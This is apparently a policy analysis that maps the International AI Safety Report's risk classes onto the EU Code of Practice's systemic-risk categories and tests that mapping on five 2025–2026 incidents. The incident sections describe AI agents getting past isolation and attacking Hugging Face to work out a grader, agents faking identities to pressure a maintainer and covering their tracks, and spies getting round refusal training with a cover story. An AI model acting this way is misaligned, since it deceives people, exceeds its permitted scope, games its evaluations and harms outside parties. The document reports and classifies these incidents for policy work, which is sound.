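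| A hacker releases a model that breaks into computers and runs copies of itself that nobody can stop | Cyber offence; loss of control | Cyber offence; loss of control |
| A model tricks a central bank governor into giving up his password, and spies shut down the payment system | Cyber offence | Cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
| A gang calls a million pensioners in their grandchildren's voices to get their banking passwords | Fake content | Harmful manipulation; cyber offence? |
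| A saboteur's model lies to the officials who could stop it until it is too late | Loss of control | Loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| An AI system in charge of nuclear weapons ignores an order to stand down | Loss of control | Loss of control; CBRN? |
| A researcher follows a model's faulty plan and a pathogen escapes | Reliability | CBRN |
| A railway model blocks its own shutdown for an hour | Reliability | Loss of control |
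| An agent attacks widely used software without instructions | Reliability | Cyber offence? |
| A model hides its errors from the officials deciding whether to keep it, until an audit exposes them | Reliability | Harmful manipulation? |
| AI sales agents learn by themselves to put more pressure on customers of one religion | Bias | Harmful manipulation? |
| Most banks rely on one model whose decisions are too fast to correct | Single points of failure | Loss of control? |
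| A popular coding model puts the same security hole into thousands of products | Single points of failure | Cyber offence? |
| A campaign works out which voters are ill and frightens each of them accordingly | Privacy | Harmful manipulation? |
| Thieves use a model to steal a country's medical records | Privacy | Cyber offence? |

The pensioners' case has some support in the Code's history. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included "largescale fraud" in harmful manipulation, and its glossary classified phishing with impersonation as a cyberattack. The final definition of manipulation no longer mentions fraud, but a million calls still target a large population through deception.

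### Where the other nine appear in the Code

Appendix 1.1 of the Code lists the five broad types of harm from which a company starts its own search for systemic risks: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues add a list of examples that companies "will draw upon" in this search. The table matches the nine with these examples and with the sources of risk in Appendix 1.3.

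| Risk in the Report | Nearest example in Appendix 1.1 | Related source in Appendix 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content | Illegal or false content, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights |
| Reliability issues | Major accidents | Lack of performance reliability; a tendency to make things up |
| Bias | Non-discrimination | Discriminatory bias |
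| Labour market risks | Economic security | None |
| Global AI R&D divide | Concentration of power, loosely | None |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Critical sectors or infrastructure; concentration of power | Number of business users and end-users |
| Environment | The environment | Vulnerability of the ecological environment |
| Privacy | Privacy and the protection of personal data | Capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights |
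| Copyright | None | None |

A company's duty depends on which column a risk appears in. If the risk is an example in Appendix 1.1, the company has to consider it and decide whether it is systemic. If the company decides that it is, the risk gets the same treatment as the four categories, including extra safeguards and a repeat assessment if the company finds the risk unacceptable. If not, the process ends.

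The company considers the sources in Appendix 1.3 when identifying where systemic risks could come from. An unreliable model doesn't need its own scenario, but its unreliability matters to a scenario in which a laboratory follows bad instructions. The Report's evidence on reliability is therefore useful in a CBRN assessment, even though that evidence isn't about CBRN.

The AI R&D divide fits the Code worst. It mainly harms countries outside the few that lead in AI, whereas the Code covers effects on the EU market. A country in Africa could fall far behind without any company having a duty to examine that risk.

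Copyright is absent from both appendices for a different reason. The wider Code of Practice covers it in a separate chapter, which applies to providers of all general-purpose models, not just the most capable ones. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) criticises that chapter because its limits on data collection mostly concern web crawling (the automatic copying of web pages), and companies have other ways to get data. Still, copyright has more concrete rules than most of the nine.

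### Deciding whether a risk is systemic

A company uses Appendix 1.2 of the Code to decide whether a risk is systemic. The appendix adds six contributing characteristics to the three essential ones from Article 3(65) of the AI Act. The Code doesn't state how many contributing characteristics a risk needs or how much weight each one has. They can strengthen the case that a risk is systemic, but by the ordinary meaning of "essential" they can't make up for a missing essential characteristic.

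The table applies all nine to three of the omitted harms. The entries are judgments, and a company with data on its own model might judge differently.

| Characteristic | Biased hiring tools | Job losses from automation | Non-consensual intimate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: specific to high-impact capabilities | Doubtful | Depends on the work | Doubtful |
| Essential: significant impact on the EU market | Yes, if many employers use them | Yes, if losses are large | Probably |
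| Essential: impact can spread across the value chain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contributing: grows with capabilities | In some cases | Yes | Somewhat, as images get more realistic |
| Contributing: grows with reach | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contributing: can happen quickly | Yes | Uncertain | Yes |
| Contributing: can set off other risks | Possibly | Yes | Not much |
| Contributing: hard to reverse | Partly | Yes | Yes |
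| Contributing: a few actors or events do disproportionate damage | Yes | No | Yes |

Appendix 1.1 includes non-discrimination among its examples, so a company has to consider bias. If a developer's model favours male applicants and hundreds of recruitment firms build products on it, the impact could be significant and would spread down the value chain, as the third essential characteristic describes. The first characteristic is harder to meet, because much weaker models are biased too. A company could reasonably conclude that biased hiring isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and therefore not treat it as a systemic risk. It would still have to consider discriminatory bias as a possible source of other systemic risks, such as manipulation that exploits people's religion or ethnicity.

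The company could also define the risk more narrowly, as discrimination by AI recruiters working without supervision. If only the most advanced models can run a whole recruitment process unsupervised, then this risk is specific to those models. The outcome depends partly on how broadly the company defines the risk before testing it, and the Code has no rule about that.

Job loss is harder to find in Appendix 1.1, where the nearest example is economic security. Job loss caused by a modest writing assistant that replaces junior staff lacks the first essential characteristic. Job loss caused by a model that does several weeks of an accountant's work by itself probably has it, as long as weaker models can't do the same. If such models put many Europeans out of work, the job loss would have the other two characteristics as well, since it would come through the many firms that build on the models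 or buy the resulting products. A company that accepted this reasoning would have to assess job loss in full. It is less clear what the company could then do about the risk, because customers are paying for the same capability that replaces the accountant.

The first essential characteristic is also a problem for intimate images, because making a fake nude of a classmate takes an image generator, not a frontier model. CDT Europe's *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024) cites 2023 research on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and the models of that year were far weaker than today's. Yet the harm has most of the contributing characteristics. One person can target many victims within minutes, and nobody can reliably remove every copy afterwards. The Code explicitly lists these images as something to consider, but a company can do so and still decide that no further work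 is necessary.

Most of these cases therefore depend on how strictly we read "specific to". The phrase seems to mean more than "increases with", because Appendix 1.2 has a separate entry among the contributing characteristics for risks that increase with capabilities. But a very strict reading would exclude risks the drafters clearly wanted to include. For example, small models can also be persuasive, so part of harmful manipulation might fail the same test as bias if it weren't already on the list.

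A company can't rule out a risk entirely in private. According to Torchio and Goodger, companies have to document how they decide which further risks are systemic and publish summaries. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) notes that the AI Act also requires providers of these models to report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A developer might therefore have to report a case of discrimination even if it had earlier decided that discrimination wasn't a systemic risk.

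### How discrimination left the list

The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice listed six categories of risk, which were early versions of the present four, large-scale discrimination, and the automated use of models for AI research and development. Summaries by the law firms Latham & Watkins and DLA Piper (*EU AI Office publishes a first draft*) agree on the draft's contents. The EU's AI Office published it on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

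| Version | Listed risks | Large-scale discrimination | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | On the list | On the list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | On the list, if illegal | Part of "loss of human oversight" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Moved to a list of other risks for "potential consideration" | Part of loss of control |
| Final version, July 2025 | Four | An example in Appendix 1.1; bias is also a source of risk | Part of loss of control; also a source of risk |

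Automated AI research lost its separate entry within five weeks, when the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved it into loss of human oversight. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the draft to 19 December 2024. The stated concern was that much faster research could lead to unpredictable developments in the most capable models. The final definition of loss of control still mentions "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" as a possible origin of the risk.

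Discrimination's demotion was more substantial. The second draft defined it as a risk from a model's own tendencies and excluded intentional misuse, so it would have been a close counterpart to bias, which the Report classes as a malfunction. Between Christmas 2024 and March 2025, the number of the thirteen subsections with counterparts fell from five to four.

The drafts also explain some details of the present mapping. The second draft's CBRN category covered only attacks with weapons, and the third draft added accidents. Without that change, the Code's category would be much closer to the Report's subsection. The third draft also tied manipulation to techniques that an AI system might use "irrespective of the intention" of the company behind it. The final definition drops this wording and refers to "strategic distortion" instead. The drafters may have wanted to exclude unplanned influence,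 such as a chatbot's flattery, or only to shorten the definition.

The final Code still has two tiers of systemic risk in practice, because the four specified risks count as identified automatically while every other risk has to qualify. Torchio and Goodger welcome the final version because, in their view, it no longer ranks systemic risks this way. The text partly supports their view, since it drops the phrase "potential consideration" and requires companies to draw on the wider list of examples.

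### The dispute over fundamental rights

CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the digital-rights organisation Center for Democracy & Technology, objected to the list in its comments on the first draft. It said the drafters had put speculative dangers ahead of harms for which there was already good evidence. It wanted them to drop the words "large-scale" and "illegal" from the entry on discrimination, arguing that discrimination against a small minority might never count as large-scale and that the law does not cover some grounds for discrimination, such as income. It also asked for new entries on sexual abuse images, invasions of privacy and mass surveillance.

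In late 2024, CDT Europe could say there was little evidence that AI added much to the danger of cyberattacks, but AISI's tests on simulated networks have since made that claim outdated. The argument has held up better for biological weapons, because the trial with novices was inconclusive.

CDT objected on legal grounds when the third draft removed discrimination from the list. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to negative effects on fundamental rights, and recital 110 mentions bias, discrimination and privacy. Under the recital, systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. CDT therefore thinks that the developer of any model powerful enough to fall under these rules should assess the model's effects on rights, even if no one has shown that those effects come from its most advanced capabilities.

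The drafters had explained in the third draft that they wanted the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called the removed risks serious but said that other laws dealt with them better, naming the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

The drafters have the stronger position on the wording of the AI Act. Article 3(65) itself requires that a risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and a recital can't remove that condition. CDT replies that some discrimination does come from advanced capabilities. It cites research on prejudice against African American English, which found that larger models can understand the dialect better but be more prejudiced against its speakers. This shows that a risk to rights can grow with capabilities, but not quite that the risk is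 specific to them, since the smaller models were prejudiced too.

CDT also points out that the 2025 Report recognises privacy and environmental harm as "systemic risks", and concludes that the Code departs from an international consensus. But the Report does not use that term in the AI Act's sense, so its label is not evidence of what the Act covers. The Report does support a weaker version of CDT's argument, because Article 56 requires the Code to take international approaches into account, and the Report is good evidence that experts from many countries regard these as serious risks of general-purpose AI.

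CDT is more convincing about the other laws, each of which has a gap:

- The AI Act's stricter rules on AI systems apply mainly to the company that makes a high-risk product, such as a hiring tool. That company has to manage only the risks it can reduce through the product's design or by giving users technical information. If the bias comes from a model it bought, it may be unable to do much.
- The GDPR protects personal data, but European regulators decide case by case whether a model contains any, and developers have a lot of freedom in choosing their own precautions.
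- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A model developer that doesn't run such a service has no duty under it.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and it doesn't require any assessment of fundamental rights.

A law amending the AI Act has since narrowed one gap and widened another. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, which gives victims more protection than an entry in Appendix 1.1 could. But the law also postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The drafters relied partly on the AI Act's rules for systems when they took discrimination off the list, so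 their case for removing it is, for now, weaker than it was in March 2025.

Adding more categories would also have drawbacks. CDT Europe itself warned that broad definitions could lead companies to suppress legitimate speech, and that careless measures against sexual images could affect sex education. A longer list would also spread a company's testing budget across more risks. Torchio and Goodger nevertheless want the AI Office to add discrimination during its review of the Code, a review they expect by 2027 at the latest.

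### The count for the 2026 Report

The 2026 Report has eight risk subsections, down from thirteen. Bengio and colleagues removed the subsections on bias, the R&D divide, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, and copyright. They added one on human autonomy.

| Risk in the 2026 Report | Counterpart in the Code | Match with the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | None | None |
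| Influence and manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Overlaps |
| Cyberattacks | Cyber offence | Overlaps |
| Biological and chemical risks | CBRN | Contained in |
| Reliability challenges | None | None |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Contained in |
| Labour market impacts | None | None |
| Risks to human autonomy | Harmful manipulation, in part | Overlaps |

The subsection "Biological and chemical risks" is still under malicious use, so it doesn't cover accidents by well-meaning researchers, even though its title sounds broader than the old one, which referred to attacks.

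Four of the eight subsections have a dedicated counterpart, and autonomy has a partial one because of the companion apps. The share with a counterpart has risen from 31% to 50% only because the Report dropped some subsections. The Code covers no more than it did before.

Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Uncertainty about these risks is high, they say, so a careful review of the evidence is especially valuable. They add that other bodies are examining the wider effects of AI, in particular the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the new edition leaves out, but doesn't mention the R&D divide or market concentration.

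This focus resembles the Code's condition that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, and it removed several of the same risks. Job losses, however, stayed in the Report as an emerging risk, while no draft of the Code has included them among its listed categories. A company that argues that job losses are unrelated to frontier capabilities would have to explain why the 2026 Report treats them as a frontier risk.

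The older edition is still the one to use for the subjects the 2026 Report dropped. That report has no subsection on discrimination or privacy, so a company that consults only it when considering these risks under Appendix 1.1 could wrongly conclude that the experts no longer think they matter.

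## Testing the crosswalk on real events

The crosswalk is based mostly on invented events, whose facts are all given. Real incidents are harder to label because the public usually learns about them from company reports that leave things out, and because a single incident can contain several acts with different causes. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 show where two readers of the same reports could choose different labels, and whether those labels fit the crosswalk.

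### How to label an event

Before opening either list, the person labelling an event (the coder) writes down four facts.

| Fact | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| What happened | The field of danger, and so most of the Code's labels |
| Who intended what | Whether the event is malicious use in the Report |
| What failed | Whether an unintended harm is a malfunction or a systemic risk, and whether people lost control of a model |
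| Who was harmed, and how many | Whether the event meets conditions such as "large-scale" and "large populations" in the Code |

The Code has a similar list of what companies must record about a serious incident. It includes the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. The list doesn't mention intent, so a coder who has only such a record may lack the fact that matters most for choosing among the Report's classes.

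The Decoder reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, wants investigators of AI incidents to find out, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether AI agents deceived people or colluded, and whether training had reinforced the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so early labels should be provisional.

The coder then labels the event in each list separately, using the definitions and not the crosswalk. Ideally a different person labels each list, because someone who has just written "cyber offence" for one may be tempted to copy it into the other. If an incident contains several acts, each act gets its own labels. A failed attempt gets the labels it would have had if it had succeeded, with a note that it failed. Failed attempts are included because both lists are about risks, and the Code asks companies to look for patterns in "near misses" as well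 as in actual harm.

Finally, the coder looks up the pair of labels in the crosswalk. A "no match" is disproved by a single event that fits both labels, such as one act that was both a labour market harm and a cyberattack. No single event can disprove an overlap, because an overlap allows for events with both labels and events with only one.

### Spies who used Claude

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them.

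The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. The model did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. Anthropic had trained the model to refuse such work, but the operators got around this by claiming to work for security firms and to be testing defences.

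The people involved intended to spy, so the Report classifies this as malicious use, under cyber offence. The Code also classifies it as cyber offence. The crosswalk lists these two categories as overlapping counterparts, so the event's labels match the crosswalk.

The Code's label seems secure because its definition covers not only "large-scale" attacks but also lower barriers to entry and attack scaling. A few people who can run many intrusions at once, with minutes of work at each decision, are a good example of the last two. A second coder might still doubt that about 30 targets and a handful of successes amount to a "large-scale" attack, and might add that the group mostly used standard tools that anyone can get.

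The second coder might also add the Report's "reliability issues" label, because the model exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work. Its users didn't intend this failure, but it hindered only the spies themselves, so the label is uncertain. The failure of the model's training to refuse is a weaker reason to add the label. Developers never want their models to help spies, so by that reasoning nearly every misuse would also be a malfunction.

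This account comes from the company whose product the spies used, and it names no victims, so outsiders can't easily check it. But the labels would be the same even if the model had done only 20% of the work.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards and meant to keep the AI agents isolated from the internet and from each other, but the agents got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gained control of parts of its live systems and copied private code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

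METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but believed the scoring program would also check their method. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked. It was pointless because OpenAI's version didn't check the method.

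Under the Report's classification, this is a malfunction, since nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack anyone. Within malfunctions, it fits reliability issues better than loss of control, which applies only when there is no clear path to regaining control. According to the OpenAI technical report, the company linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, began containing them that day, and had shut down all known work involving the main models by 23 July.

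Loss of control applies here because the Code sets a lower bar for it, and OpenAI couldn't "reliably direct" its agents. It blocked the routes it knew about on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July agents had found new ones. A second coder might object that OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests at any time. On 27 June they traced suspicious activity to an earlier round of the same test, and the staff on call advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. That resembles the benefits agency whose officials could overrule its AI systems but never did, except that OpenAI did try to restrict its agents.

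Cyber offence is the less certain label in the Code, because it depends on whether "enabling" an attack includes carrying one out. An internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release did most of the damage, and a lawyer could also ask whether the Code covered it, although GPT-5.6 Sol took part too.

The crosswalk fits these labels. It gives reliability issues a firm overlap with the Code's loss of control and an uncertain one with cyber offence.

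METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and let OpenAI remove confidential information before publication. Because of these limits, the reported number of agents could change. The evidence that no person ordered the attack is much stronger, and the Report's label depends mostly on that finding.

### Fake identities in a government test

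Later that month, agents being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also attacked outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused to approve the change, and AISI found no evidence that the agents had done any real harm.

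AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It hadn't told them to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that this instruction was necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. But some agents behaved this way even when their instructions would have let them solve the task properly.

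In the Report's classification, this is again a malfunction, under reliability issues. A second coder might blame AISI's setup instead of the model, but that wouldn't change the class, because AISI's staff plainly didn't intend the attempt. It failed, so the coder marks it as a near miss.

None of the Code's labels is secure in this case:

- Cyber offence requires the wider reading of "enabling", and the scale of the attack depends on how many people would have installed the altered software.
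- Harmful manipulation requires a large population or a high-stakes decision-maker. The maintainer of an obscure program is neither, but if thousands of companies install the program automatically, approving a change to it is a high-stakes decision.
- Loss of control is doubtful because AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, and it had never given the instruction that would have shown whether the agents could be directed.

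One coder could therefore choose no label from the Code, while another could choose three. The crosswalk allows either answer because reliability issues overlap with all three categories, though two of those overlaps have question marks.

### Sexualised images made by Grok

From late December 2025, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, edit pictures of people to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.

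The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, reached a higher figure by counting men and children too. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 9 January, and estimated that about three million of the total were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children. Both figures count sexualised images, so they may include some that the person shown had agreed to.

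The 2026 International AI Safety Report classifies non-consensual intimate imagery as malicious use and notes a lack of systematic data on how common such harms are. The matching subsection of the 2025 Report is "Harm to individuals through fake content."

Intent is the doubtful step, because many thousands of people made these requests for different reasons. Some may have meant the pictures as a joke, but they still deliberately made sexualised pictures of people who hadn't agreed to it. Those pictures are the harm, so malicious use still fits. A second coder might prefer malfunction, arguing that the chatbot should have refused. X restricted the feature on 14 January, but by then Grok had produced what users asked for millions of times.

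None of the Code's four categories applies. The images humiliated people, but nobody was using them to change the beliefs or behaviour of a large population. A second coder could argue for classifying them as harmful manipulation if a group had organised the images to drive women politicians out of public life, but the counts alone don't show such a plan.

The crosswalk fits this case as well. It doesn't match fake content to CBRN or loss of control, and fake content only partly overlaps with cyber offence and harmful manipulation, so an event can fall outside both. The EU's later ban on AI-generated intimate imagery doesn't change the Code's label, because the ban is a separate rule.

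### Fewer jobs for young workers

The fifth case concerns employment across many occupations rather than a single incident. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the US payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It ranks occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models and compares employment at different ages.

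Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations thus ended about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them losing or leaving their jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

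The same measure gave a gap of 15% in July 2025. The headline figures in earlier versions of the study, 13% and 16%, come from a different method that adjusts for changes at each firm, so the four numbers don't form a single series.

The employers presumably intended to run their businesses, and the gap could arise without any system failing. If AI caused the gap, it belongs under labour market risks, which the Report classes as systemic. But it is doubtful that AI caused it, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they are describing a pattern, not estimating AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys, and some differences between the occupations began before ChatGPT.

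Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the gap. That explanation is now weaker, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. This is reasonable evidence that AI had some effect, but it doesn't show how much of the 19% is due to AI. A second coder could therefore refuse to label the gap an AI harm.

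Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't might help, but these firms may also differ in other ways that affect hiring.

Under the Code, the gap belongs to none of the four categories, whatever caused it. This agrees with the crosswalk, which has "no match" for labour market risks in every column. The Code's open-ended route is still available, but payroll records don't show which AI model an employer used, if any, so they can't show that the harm was specific to high-impact capabilities.

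### Counting the labels

A question mark in the next table means that a second coder could reasonably leave the label out.

| Case | Label in the 2025 Report | Label in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | Cyber offence; reliability issues? | Cyber offence |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Reliability issues | Loss of control; cyber offence? |
| AISI's test runs | Reliability issues | Cyber offence?; harmful manipulation?; loss of control? |
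| Grok's images | Fake content | None |
| Young workers | Labour market risks? | None |

The number of labels per case depends on whether the uncertain ones count.

| Labels per case | Report, secure labels only | Report, all labels | Code, secure labels only | Code, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Several | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The Report usually gives an event one label, because its classes cover most of the ways harm can come about. The Code is more likely to give it none or several, since a harm can fall outside all four categories or into more than one.

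None of the five cases contradicts the crosswalk, but the test was easy to pass. Most of the relevant entries are overlaps, which no event can refute. The crosswalk already included an agent's unrequested attack as an example, so two of the cases were unlikely to contradict it.

The cases show that readers could misuse the table by treating counterparts as translations. They would then turn every "cyber offence" in the Code into "cyber offence" in the Report, which is right for the espionage campaign but wrong for Hugging Face. Going from the Report to the Code, they would miss the Code's loss of control label because "reliability issues" has no counterpart. The five cases were picked for their interest, so they can show how the table fails but not how often. Estimating a failure rate would require a sample chosen without regard to interest.

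### Common errors in labelling

Someone classifying an event can easily infer intent from the type of harm. For example, a person who reads that private code was copied from Hugging Face may assume there was a thief and write "malicious use" without asking who wanted the code copied. One safeguard is to answer the question about intent by naming a person or group, such as "Chinese state-sponsored hackers", rather than an event, such as "the attack".

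A related error is to treat the AI agent as the malicious actor. Inventing identities to deceive a stranger would be malicious if a person did it, and some agents' reasoning seems to support the comparison. According to OpenAI, one of its agents described an attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. But Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). AISI isn't sure how far its agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

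The coder doesn't have to settle what the agents understood, because the Report's class depends on what people intended. If agents counted as malicious actors, a misaligned model that resisted its developers would be a case of malicious use, and the Report's main example of loss of control would no longer be a malfunction. The distinction also matters for prevention, because checking customers' identities might have stopped the spies but couldn't have stopped OpenAI's own test. If human attackers adopt groups of agents like these, as OpenAI expects, the same behaviour would be malicious use.

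Coders also make mistakes by forcing every event into exactly one category. If OpenAI recorded the Hugging Face attack only as cyber offence, it might write scenarios about criminals and overlook its own test environment. Its technical report avoids this by drawing separate lessons for security and for alignment. The same habit leads people to put Grok's images under harmful manipulation because they feel that such a serious event must fit some category. "None" is a valid label, even for an event that a company may have to report as a serious incident.

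### Why incidents favour sudden harms

Four of the five cases happened within days or weeks, which is typical of tests built on incidents. A harm is recorded as an incident only if someone notices it, connects it to AI and writes it down. A security alert exposed AISI's agents while they were still running, but a company's decision not to advertise a junior job triggers no alert, and the person who would have got the job never finds out.

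The Code's reporting rules suit sudden harms too. A company records when an incident started and ended, and has two to 15 days to make its first report, depending on the harm. The employment gap has no clear starting date, and after more than three years of data, economists still can't say how much of it AI caused.

Collecting more incidents wouldn't correct this bias, because the new ones would be selected in the same way. A crosswalk tested only on incidents would be tested often on cyber offence but rarely on labour markets or passive loss of control. Its entries for those two risks could be wrong for years without any event exposing the mistake.

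The causes of a sudden harm can develop over months. OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another on 12 May, two months before the attack, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the cheating that led up to it. A coder who recorded only the events of 11 to 13 July would miss that history.

A better test would start from the Report's thirteen subsections and look for a case of each, including those covering risks that produce no incidents. For gradual risks, the coder would need regular measurements. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) promise monthly updates of the main results in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, which would show whether the gap is growing even while its cause remains uncertain.

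## Choosing which list to use, and what each one hides

A developer about to release a model needs a list of risks to work out what to test, while a government worried about young people's jobs needs one to work out how bad things could get and which of its departments should act. The table compares the two lists on five questions that come up for both.

| Question | Three classes | Four categories |
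|---|---|---|
| Who meant harm? | Somebody, for malicious use; nobody, for most of the rest | Not recorded |
| Who can prevent it? | The cause gives a first clue | Mainly the developer, by assumption |
| How severe could it be? | Not recorded | Mostly severe, but with no ranking among the four |
| What can a developer measure before release? | Little, because intent and widespread use come later | Capabilities in each field, and some of the model's tendencies |
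| Which remedy fits? | The cause rules some remedies out | Safeguards that a developer can apply |

The three classes separate cases that look alike. OpenAI's test agents and the spies who used Claude both broke into other people's networks, but only the spies were customers whom a company could ban. Filing both under "cyber offence" hides that difference.

A harm's cause is only a rough guide to who can prevent it, though. Grok's sexualised images count as malicious use, yet X could have stopped most of them by restricting one feature.

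The classes also don't separate risks by severity. Malicious use includes both a hoax about a village council and a deliberately started pandemic. A single capability can also be relevant to all three classes. Hacking skill, for example, is relevant to the Report's section on cyber offence when a criminal uses it, to reliability when an agent attacks without instructions, and to single points of failure when one flaw could stop every bank. A tester who has measured that skill has to look in all three classes to find out why it matters.

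The four categories give the tester one place to put the result, but a score on a hacking test is the same whether the eventual attacker is a spy or the model itself. Gradual harm is even harder to find by testing, since Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't require any single model to fail a test. The categories also draw attention to the developer even when someone else could do more, such as a bank that calls customers back before making an unusual transfer.

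### A framework built on the four categories

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code's list into a working document. It is a template written in the voice of a hypothetical developer, not any company's actual policy. It repeats the Code's four definitions and keeps a version of the open-ended route for other risks.

Each category then needs risk tiers, which are levels of capability that trigger extra safeguards. These are the examples in the August 2025 version:

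| Category | Example of a tier |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | The model solves, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours |
| CBRN | The model makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people |
| Loss of control: AI research | The model completes, half the time, machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed |
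| Loss of control: sabotage | The model could undermine the developer's security, monitoring or safety research |
| Harmful manipulation | A placeholder, with a note that the developer should define a measurable tier |

A developer can test for most of these, which is an advantage over "malfunctions". But METR's CBRN tier covers less than the Code's definition. METR leaves out radiological weapons because it expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because the materials are so hard to get. The tier also omits accidents, because it concerns people who are trying to make weapons. That leaves chemical and biological attacks, which are two of the eight combinations of hazard and event in the Code's definition and the two in the title of the 2025 Report's subsection. A company could therefore adopt the Code's broad heading and still test only what the Report's narrower one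 covers.

The tiers have a similar gap for loss of control. They measure how well a model can do research or sabotage a company, which could plausibly lead to loss of control, but not whether people can still direct the model or shut it down.

METR also has to consider cause again when it chooses safeguards. For cyber offence and CBRN, the developer checks the identity of customers who want advanced help and watches for malicious use. For sabotage, it limits the permissions of its own AI agents and monitors their reasoning. This division between safeguards against dangerous users and safeguards against a dangerous model is close to the Report's distinction between malicious use and malfunctions.

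The four categories are also convenient for forecasting, though not all equally so. Under METR's template, the developer estimates when its models may reach the next tier of each risk. A forecaster can answer that because the tier describes an observable result, whereas "When will malfunctions become serious?" doesn't specify one. Harmful manipulation can't be properly forecast either until somebody fills in the placeholder.

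METR's November 2025 version adds the requirements of California's SB 53 and marks which provisions come from that law, which from the Code or the AI Act, and which from none of them. It also adds reports on the risks of using models inside the company.

### What real companies track

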